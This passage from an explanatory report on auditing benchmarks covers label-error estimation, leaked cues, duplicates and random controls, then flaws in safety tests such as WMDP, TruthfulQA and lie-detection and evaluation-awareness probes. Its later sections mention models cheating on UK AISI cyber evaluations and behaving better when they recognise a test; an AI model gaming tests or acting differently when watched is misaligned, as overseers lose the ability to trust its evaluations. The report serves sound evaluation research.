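| ImageNet-Hard, ImageNet half | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 41% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 0.33 | 0.07 |

On ImageNet-A, the judges found only 1 of the 14 wrong labels the annotator found. People had already picked out clear photographs for that benchmark, so the remaining errors may be subtle, such as confusions between similar species. The annotator could also have been wrong about some of the 14, but the annotator didn't reject any correct labels among the controls.

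If auditors know how often judges reject wrong labels ($r$) and correct ones ($s$), they can turn the overall share of rejected labels ($q$) into an estimate of the error rate:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{q - s}{r - s}$$

This works only if $r$ and $s$ come from the same kind of image as the labels being audited. On the screened ImageNet images, the judges rejected 68% of the wrong labels and about 11% of the correct ones. On random ImageNet images, they rejected 7.5% of all labels. The formula then gives an error rate below zero, although 11% of the labels were wrong. Matching the images isn't always enough. With rates measured on ImageNet-A itself, the formula gives 43%, because judges that reject 7% of wrong labels and nearly 2% of correct ones provide almost no information.

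Before using judges on the blond men in CelebA, auditors would have to calibrate them on photographs of men that people had already labelled. The group has only 180 test images, so people might as well label all of them.

Judges could be more useful for text, where the groups are larger. For BIRD, Zhou and colleagues had four language models write queries without seeing the recorded one. Their program compared the results, the structure of the queries and the wording of the question, then learned which model to trust for which kind of query. On 298 tasks that people had checked, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92, compared with 0.89 for a majority vote of the four models. Some of those tasks contained errors that the BIRD team had already found and corrected, so the program may do worse on errors that nobody has noticed.

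### Spend checks where they change the score

Auditors often don't know in advance how many labels they need to check. If they recompute an ordinary confidence interval after every check and stop once it looks narrow enough, its stated confidence no longer holds. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals built so that, with the stated probability, all of them contain the true value. Auditors can therefore stop at any point and the stated confidence still holds.

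Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, combine this with a rule for choosing the next label to check. Their method, ATLAS, divides the data into strata, for example by recorded label and camera location. It predicts how likely each correction is and how much it would change the reported score. The probability of drawing the next label from stratum $g$ is roughly

$$\pi_g \propto M_g\,\sigma_g$$

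Here $M_g$ is the number of unchecked labels and $\sigma_g$ is the predicted spread of their effects on the score. Suppose two strata each have 1,000 unchecked labels, with predicted error rates of 2% and 20%. If the score is the overall error rate, the spreads are 0.14 and 0.40, so about three quarters of the checks go to the second stratum. ATLAS reserves part of its checks for purely random sampling, in case the predictions are wrong. To keep the estimate unbiased, it also weights each result in inverse proportion to its chance of being drawn. Poor predictions lengthen the audit but don't invalidate the intervals.

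The method came from wildlife monitoring in Kenya, where landowners earn payments for biodiversity. The submitted species labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts corrected the labels. The table shows the median number of checks needed to reach a set precision at 95.5% confidence.

| Data and score | ATLAS | Same intervals, random checks | Earlier confidence sequence |
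|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kenya, error rate | 603 | 814 | 4,021 |
| CIFAR-10N, error rate | 790 | 980 | 4,035 |
| ImageNet, error rate | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 |
| Kenya, diversity | 1,625 | 2,550 | over 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst three classes | 3,850 | 6,550 | over 10,000 |

For error rates, where the target was 2 points either way, most of the reduction in labels to check on the Kenyan data came from the better intervals. Choosing which labels to check lowered the number only from 814 to 603. That choice mattered more for the last score, the average share of correct labels in the three classes with the most errors, where the target was 5% of the score's value. This score is the closest of these to worst-group accuracy because both depend on a few bad groups that the auditor doesn't know in advance.

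Lin and colleagues didn't test worst-group accuracy itself. ATLAS would add little for CelebA's blond men, but it could help with the 8,769 toxic comments that mention an identity in the CivilComments test set. A margin of 2 points would still be wide for comparing debiasing methods that differ by a point. ATLAS treats the expert's answer as correct, so it can't replace a second annotator.

### Partial inputs reveal leaked cues

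The simplest test for a leaked cue is to remove the part of the input that should be necessary and see whether a model can still find the answer.

For Waterbirds, an auditor would train a classifier to predict the bird's class from the background scene alone, using data in which each class has equal numbers of land and water scenes. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, should be close to 50%. A clearly higher score would mean that the scenes behind waterbirds differ from those behind landbirds in some unrecorded way. The auditor needs the original scenes because blacking out the bird leaves its silhouette.

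The matching test uses the bird alone on plain grey. The auditor should repeat it with trimmed masks and filled-in silhouettes to check for cues in the bird's edge and outline.

A model should need both sentences to label a MultiNLI example, but Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simple classifier could get about 53% right from the second sentence alone, compared with about a third by guessing. For multiple-choice questions about images, such as those in SpuriVerse, the auditor can give a model only the picture and the answer options. If the model still does better than chance without the question, the options or the picture contain cues to the answer.

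Auditors should score these tests by group, since a cue may leak in only one of them, and should allow for chance variation in small samples. On 180 images, a model that guesses between two classes can easily score anywhere from 43% to 57%. A score above chance shows only that a cue is available. To find out whether a model uses it, an auditor has to change the cue in the full input and see whether the model's answers change.

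### Copies across training and test data

A model can also score well on a test image because it saw a copy in training. In *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings*, Rost, Figlia and colleagues (2026) searched for such copies in AQUA20, a benchmark of underwater photographs. They compared the files byte by byte, then the decoded pixels, and then two perceptual hashes, which are short codes that stay similar when an image changes slightly. They inspected the matches between training and test data by eye.

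Of the 1,612 test images, 94 (5.8%) had an exact or near copy in the training data. Yet removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, and F1 averaged over the classes by at most 0.06 points. Simple arithmetic explains why. If a share $d$ of the test images have copies and the model gets all of those right, while its accuracy on the rest is $a$, the copies raise its score by

$$d\,(1-a)$$

With 5.8% copies and 91% accuracy, the copies raise the score by at most about 0.5 points. The effect could be much larger in a worst group. In AQUA20 the copies were concentrated in a few classes, and 17.1% of the turtle test images had one. If 17.1% of a group's images had copies, and a model were right on all of those but only 60% of the rest, the copies would raise its score on the group by almost 7 points.

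The effect of cleaning the test data also depends on the type of model. Gröger and colleagues estimated that 14.8% of Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs, consists of near duplicates. Removing the problem images from the test data lowered F1 by 4.1 points for a classifier that looks up the most similar training images, but by only 0.6 points for a linear classifier.

Perceptual hashes miss many altered copies. When Gröger and colleagues rotated, flipped, resized or blurred images, a standard hash did little better than chance at finding the copies in one dataset. When they instead compared features from a network trained on the same images without labels, almost all true copies ranked above other pairs. With this method, they estimated that 5.4% of the images in ISIC-2019, a version of the skin-lesion archive, are near duplicates not identified in its records. Their estimate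 for CelebA was only 0.4%, which is probably too low, since Wu and colleagues confirmed 5,068 duplicate pairs there.

For Waterbirds, the auditor should search for copied birds and copied scenes separately. Two images with the same scene but different birds may not look like copies when compared whole, yet a model could still remember the scene. Copies also help the auditor find label errors. In AQUA20, 23 sets of copies had images filed under more than one class.

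### Compare every edit with random ones

If an edit to a model or dataset raises a score, the auditor needs to know whether a random edit of the same size would too. Li and colleagues ran this control for their label-swap method. Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy by 11.5 points on average, while removing the same number of random examples changed it by −1.7 to +1.8 points. On a spurious correlation benchmark, the random examples should come from the same groups as the flagged ones, because removing majority-group images can raise worst-group accuracy just by changing the balance between groups.

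For representation editing, a random edit should switch off the same number of components as the real edit, and those components should be about as active. The auditor also needs enough random edits to see how much their scores vary. A real edit that was no better than random would still beat all of five random edits one time in six, but it would beat all of 19 only one time in 20. The random edits should also go through the same selection as the real one. If researchers used validation data to pick the best of ten thresholds for their edit, each random edit should get the best of ten as well.

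## What should a safety evaluation show before its results are trusted?

People who publish a safety evaluation should show how often its labels are wrong, how well a model can score through shortcuts alone, and how small a difference the evaluation can detect. Several widely used safety tests have the same kinds of flaws as Waterbirds and CelebA, and some of these flaws make a model look safer than it is.

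### Models can answer many WMDP questions without reading them

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge related to building weapons or attacking computer systems. Researchers use WMDP to test *unlearning*, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model. If unlearning works, accuracy should drop to about 25%, the level of random guessing.

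*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option answers 46% of the biology questions correctly. When three language models were given the options without the question, all three picked the right answer for the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%.

This makes it hard to tell how much a model knows. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with accuracy $g$, then

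$$\text{score} = k + (1-k)\,g$$

A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered text scored 52.8%. If it guesses at random on questions it can't answer ($g = 0.25$), that score implies it can answer 37% of the questions without guessing. If it picks the longest option instead ($g = 0.46$), the figure is 13%. A model that had lost all of its hazardous knowledge could still score 46% by picking the longest option, and unlearning would appear to have failed.

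The opposite mistake is also possible. An edit might damage only the model's ability to compare options, so accuracy falls even though the model can still write out the hazardous facts. Researchers could easily miss this because most tests of capability removal use multiple choice rather than free-form answers, as *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep their models from ever acquiring the knowledge by filtering biology texts out of the training data. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

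| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 other questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

Filtering still lowers accuracy when the shortcut questions are excluded, but the strong filter's effect shrinks from 12.9 points to 8.5. The ranking of the two filters also reverses, though they differ by only seven answers on the 868 questions. The strong filter's results on its two subsets imply an overall accuracy of 39.3%, which doesn't quite match the reported figure.

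Filtering lowered accuracy on the 405 questions by 17 to 24 points, so biological knowledge, and not just guessing, must help a model spot the right option. Removing these questions could also concentrate wrong answer keys in the remaining 868, much as failure screens do, because models that guess sensibly will rarely pick a wrong key. If all the wrong keys were in those 868, the share of questions with wrong keys would rise by almost half. Nobody seems to have checked whether removal has this effect.

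O'Brien and colleagues also used a format that doesn't present the options together. They computed the probability the model assigns to each answer by itself, corrected for length, and took the most probable one. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on the 1,076 questions that suit this format, and the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text, did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice but slightly worse in this format.

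Another problem is that the texts used for unlearning may not cover what the benchmark tests. *SHRED* (2026) searched WMDP's unlearning texts for keywords from each correct answer. At least one keyword appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many matches were accidental. A method could therefore make a model forget everything in those texts and still leave it able to answer many questions. However, keyword matching would miss answers that the texts give in other words.

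Shortcuts may also affect tests of whether unlearning lasts. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions after an attack on unlearned models. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, but in only 1 of the other 7. The attack may have partly restored a habit of guessing the longest option, but with so few questions the difference could be chance.

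*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) warned that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety after unlearning. *ICCU* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still use the original multiple-choice benchmark.

### Truthfulness and stereotype tests

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Its creators explain in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* that they designed it for free-form answers and wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of each other. They also made a multiple-choice version with one correct answer and four or five wrong ones. Because only one option is correct, any options that paraphrase each other must be wrong, so a model that sees the whole list can pick the odd one out. In a sample of 256 questions, this strategy was about 73% accurate, compared with 22% for random guessing.

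The creators responded with a version that has only two options, which removes the odd-one-out trick but not the cues in the wording. *judging by the cover*, an audit of TruthfulQA's answers, reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Suppose a model always chooses the answer that opens with a negation, and guesses if both do or neither does. If those percentages hold for the two-option pairs, its accuracy is

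$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 - 0.06) = 59.5\%$$

The audit covers six such surface features, so a rule that combined them could do better. These cues are a serious fault in a safety test because they make a model look more truthful than it is.

Faults in bias tests can also make a model look safe. Each item in CrowS-Pairs is a pair of sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly. The score is the share of pairs in which a model assigns that sentence the higher probability, and an unbiased model should score 50%. Blodgett and colleagues audited CrowS-Pairs and a similar test, StereoSet, in 2021. They found that it was often unclear which stereotype a pair was meant to test, and that the sentences in some pairs differed in irrelevant ways. If a share $u$ of the pairs is faulty, and a model picks the more stereotyped sentence in half of those and in a share $s$ of the valid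 ones, it scores $(1-u)s + 0.5u$. With $s = 70\%$ and an invented $u$ of 40%, the score is 62%, so the faulty pairs reduce the measured bias from 20 points above the unbiased score to 12.

### Lie detectors that respond to obedience

A lie-detection probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether the model's answer is honest. Its training data can contain spurious correlations. If the honest examples all follow an instruction to be honest and the dishonest ones all follow an instruction to lie, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction.

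von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on models that played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer as more honest than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

Most of the probes did well when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character, but in that set-up the label can be inferred from the system prompt alone. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt. They also built tests in which truth conflicts with another cue. In the compliance test, for example, the instruction is to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The table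 shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| DolusChat, 129,776 responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus instructions to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

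DolusChat is the largest of the training sets, but the probe trained on it almost always ranked the obedient false answer as more honest. The honest responses in DolusChat repeat information from the system prompt and the dishonest ones contradict it, so a probe can separate them by agreement with the prompt, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that.

The new probe's perfect score on the compliance test is weak evidence, because von Klinski and colleagues trained it on examples that break the same correlation. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more informative. Unidentified cues may remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests with conflicting cues but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

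*Position* (2026) instead looked for false alarms by testing published probes on sarcasm, deceptive lines that a model had been asked to recite or translate, and role-played characters such as a medieval peasant. The probes often labelled these answers deceptive, although the models weren't trying to mislead anyone. But von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false statement as a lie, while *Position* counts it as honest. A probe that flags a medieval character's mistaken claim about medicine would therefore be scored as correct under the first definition and as a false alarm under the second.

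### Detectors of evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) concluded from probes that models represent the difference between testing and deployment and may easily recognise current deception tests as artificial.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, asked whether such probes detect testing or just exam-style formatting. The probes are usually trained on structured benchmark questions and casual user messages. Devbunova had a language model rewrite real user messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and added conversational test items. A probe trained in the usual way on Llama 3.1 8B classified 94.5% of the rewritten user messages and none of the conversational test items as tests. When the training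 data included all four combinations of purpose and format, the probe classified 7.2% of the rewritten messages and 100% of the conversational test items as tests.

The improved figures may be inflated because the probe could have learned to tell the datasets apart. The conversational test items came from one dataset and the casual user messages from another, and both datasets appeared in training and testing. The probe also classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests built to test safety, as ordinary use. Either the model doesn't distinguish those prompts from ordinary use or the probe still misses tests that matter. The experiment weakens the evidence from probes but doesn't show that models fail to detect testing.

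Test and deployment transcripts still differ in format in newer data. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 98 of the 413 test transcripts and 145 of the 333 deployment transcripts show a model working as an agent, and the rest are chats. A classifier that called every chat a test and every agent transcript deployment would be right on 76% of the tests and 44% of the deployment transcripts, an average of 60%. Scoring chats and agent transcripts separately would remove this cue.

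### Finding faulty questions from models' answers

A group at Stanford used the pattern of right and wrong answers to find bad questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, started from the usual practice of summarising a model by its total score. If the total captures everything relevant about a model's ability, the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly has the form

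$$P(X_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(\theta_i - z_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $z_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function that turns any number into a probability. A more able model is then more likely to get every question right. Results on different questions should therefore correlate positively, and a question whose results correlate negatively with the rest is suspect.

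Truong and colleagues applied this method to nine benchmarks, and reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those 50 questions had real faults. Because reviewers checked only the most suspicious questions, 84% isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark. Stanford HAI's article about the work, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), gives 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks. It also says that 5% of benchmarks may have serious flaws, but the 5% in the paper refers to questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

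One of the nine was AIR-Bench, which has 5,693 prompts that test whether models go along with harmful requests. One prompt, written in heavy slang, asks for a scheming "South Asian bird" as a character in a graphic novel, using "bird" to mean a woman. Models that wrote about actual birds got better scores than models that understood the request, so the test rewarded misunderstanding as if it were safe behaviour.

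The method is less suited to tests for spurious correlations. Suppose 95% of the questions reward a misleading cue and 5% break it. Models that rely on the cue get high totals and fail the 5%, so those questions correlate negatively with the rest. They are the most useful questions in the test, and deleting them would hide the models' reliance on the cue. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that valid questions can correlate negatively when a benchmark measures several abilities, and they let experts decide whether a question is valid. The method also misses a wrong answer key if the better models tend to give the same wrong answer.

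It also needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. AIR-Bench had results from 41, and a new safety test may have results from only a few.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that organisations document their test sets and metrics, show that a system is valid and reliable, and state how far the results generalise. These principles are sound, but developers could follow them without measuring label errors in their test sets.

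The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating, like a leaked cue, lets a model pass without the skill the test should measure. Evaluators therefore have to read transcripts as well as count successes.

The institute has also published methods for making tests realistic. To study whether models would sabotage AI safety research, UK AISI built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares the simulations with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code. The comparison helps separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. According to the case study, the task may always reveal that the model is being tested, because some dangerous situations rarely arise in present-day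 use.

### Seven requirements

Each of these requirements responds to a failure that researchers have documented.

1. *An error rate for each group, with an interval and a definition of "error".* An earlier audit of GSM8K marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, counting only ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. When Truong and colleagues also counted right answers that the grading program rejected, such as "$7.00" instead of "$7", about 30 of the first 100 questions were faulty.
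2. *Scores on both the original and the corrected labels.* DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original GSM8K and second on the revised version. Someone who sees only one of these results can't tell how much the labels matter.
3. *A leaked-cue baseline.* Reports on WMDP's biology questions should compare a model with the 46% from picking the longest option as well as with the 25% from random guessing.
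4. *A random-intervention control.* In the smallest CLIP model that Gandelsman and colleagues edited, the best of five random edits achieved more than half of the gain from switching off the location heads.
5. *Selection data kept apart from test data.* The headline gains that Joseph and colleagues reported for edits to CLIP came from the autoencoders that did best on the test set. *EvalDetectBench* picks its questions separately for each model, so the transcripts used to pick them should stay out of the final score.
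6. *Corrections with version numbers.* TruthfulQA has a free-form version, the original multiple-choice version and a two-option version. A bare "TruthfulQA score" doesn't identify the test.
7. *A claim no finer than the measured noise.* The strong and weak filters in *Deep Ignorance* differ by seven answers out of 868, which is too little to call either one better.

The random-intervention control matters when researchers claim that an intervention has made a safety test show a model's natural behaviour. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports that adding a fixed vector to a model's activations can suppress its awareness of being tested. If behaviour gets worse afterwards, the model may have been behaving well only because it recognised the test, or the vector may have disturbed its behaviour directly. Adding random vectors of the same size shows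 how much disturbance to expect.

Beating random vectors isn't enough, however, because a large effect can come from a shortcut instead of the trait that researchers meant to change. *Representational Control over Self-Report &amp; Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering effects with those of random directions and also removed a shortcut component from the steering vectors. For vectors built from task instructions, removing that component eliminated almost all of the effect on behaviour but little of the effect on the models' self-reports.

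### Errors that make a model look safe need the stricter check

An error that makes a model look safe can put a dangerous model into use. It is also harder to find than an error that makes a model look unsafe, which can delay a release or waste a week of an engineer's time.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are harmful. An automatic grader catches 5 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, about 20. A reviewer can read all 25 flagged answers in an afternoon and discard the false alarms. The 5 missed answers are among the 975 that passed. A random sample of 150 of those would include at least one of the 5 only about 57% of the time.

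People also look harder for errors they want to find. A developer whose model scores badly has a commercial reason to read the failures and dispute the labels, but has little reason to check the passes when the model scores well. This creates the same bias as checking only a model's failures.

Evaluators who want to declare a model safe should check a random sample of the passes and use the upper end of the confidence interval for the failure rate. If 1,000 independent trials show no failures, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%. If the grader misses half of all failures, the rate could be about 0.6%. If a result only triggers further investigation, checking the flagged cases is enough.

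But false alarms can also do harm. People may learn to ignore a lie detector that keeps flagging sarcasm. An error that makes an unprotected model look more dangerous can also make a safeguard look more effective. The shortcut questions in WMDP added about 4 points to the strong filter's apparent effect.

### When the objections hold

One objection to correcting benchmarks is that relabelling often leaves rankings almost unchanged, as it did for ImageNet models. WMDP also supports this objection. O'Brien and colleagues tested seven models on its biology questions, and removing the 405 shortcut questions left all seven in the same order. The original benchmark is therefore good enough for someone who only wants to rank two very different models on biology. But every model's accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points, which matters if a safety decision depends on a threshold. In the format without visible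 options, 3 of the 21 pairs of models changed order.

Evaluators have good reason to limit an audit when checking the labels requires scarce experts. Truong and colleagues had two licensed medical professionals review the medical questions, and a full check of WMDP would need people who know the hazardous subjects. Skipping the quick checks is harder to justify. Finding the longest option takes a few lines of code, and the Stanford method ranks 1,000 questions in about a minute once the models' answers are available. These checks may be enough for a low-stakes test whose results won't affect any decisions.

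Researchers can still compare corrected results with older ones if someone kept the older models' individual answers. They can rescore every model on the new labels, and for the reduced WMDP they only have to drop 405 questions. They can't do this for a closed model that its developer has withdrawn, leaving only a total score, so they should report that score under the old version number and run new models on both versions. Stanford HAI quotes Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, as saying the reaction to their work was "mixed". Most people agree that benchmarks need to be more reliable, but many are reluctant to commit to maintaining them.

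Auditors do bring their own judgement, and for some labels more checking won't remove it. Whether a character's false statement counts as a lie depends on what the lie detector is for. If the aim is to protect users from false medical advice, the definition of von Klinski and colleagues makes sense. If the aim is to catch a model that is trying to deceive its developers, the definition in *Position* fits better. Auditors should publish the rule they used and, where reasonable people would choose a different one, report the score under both. The objection has little force against plain mistakes, such as a grader that accepts "$7" and rejects "$7.00", which is wrong under any sensible definition.
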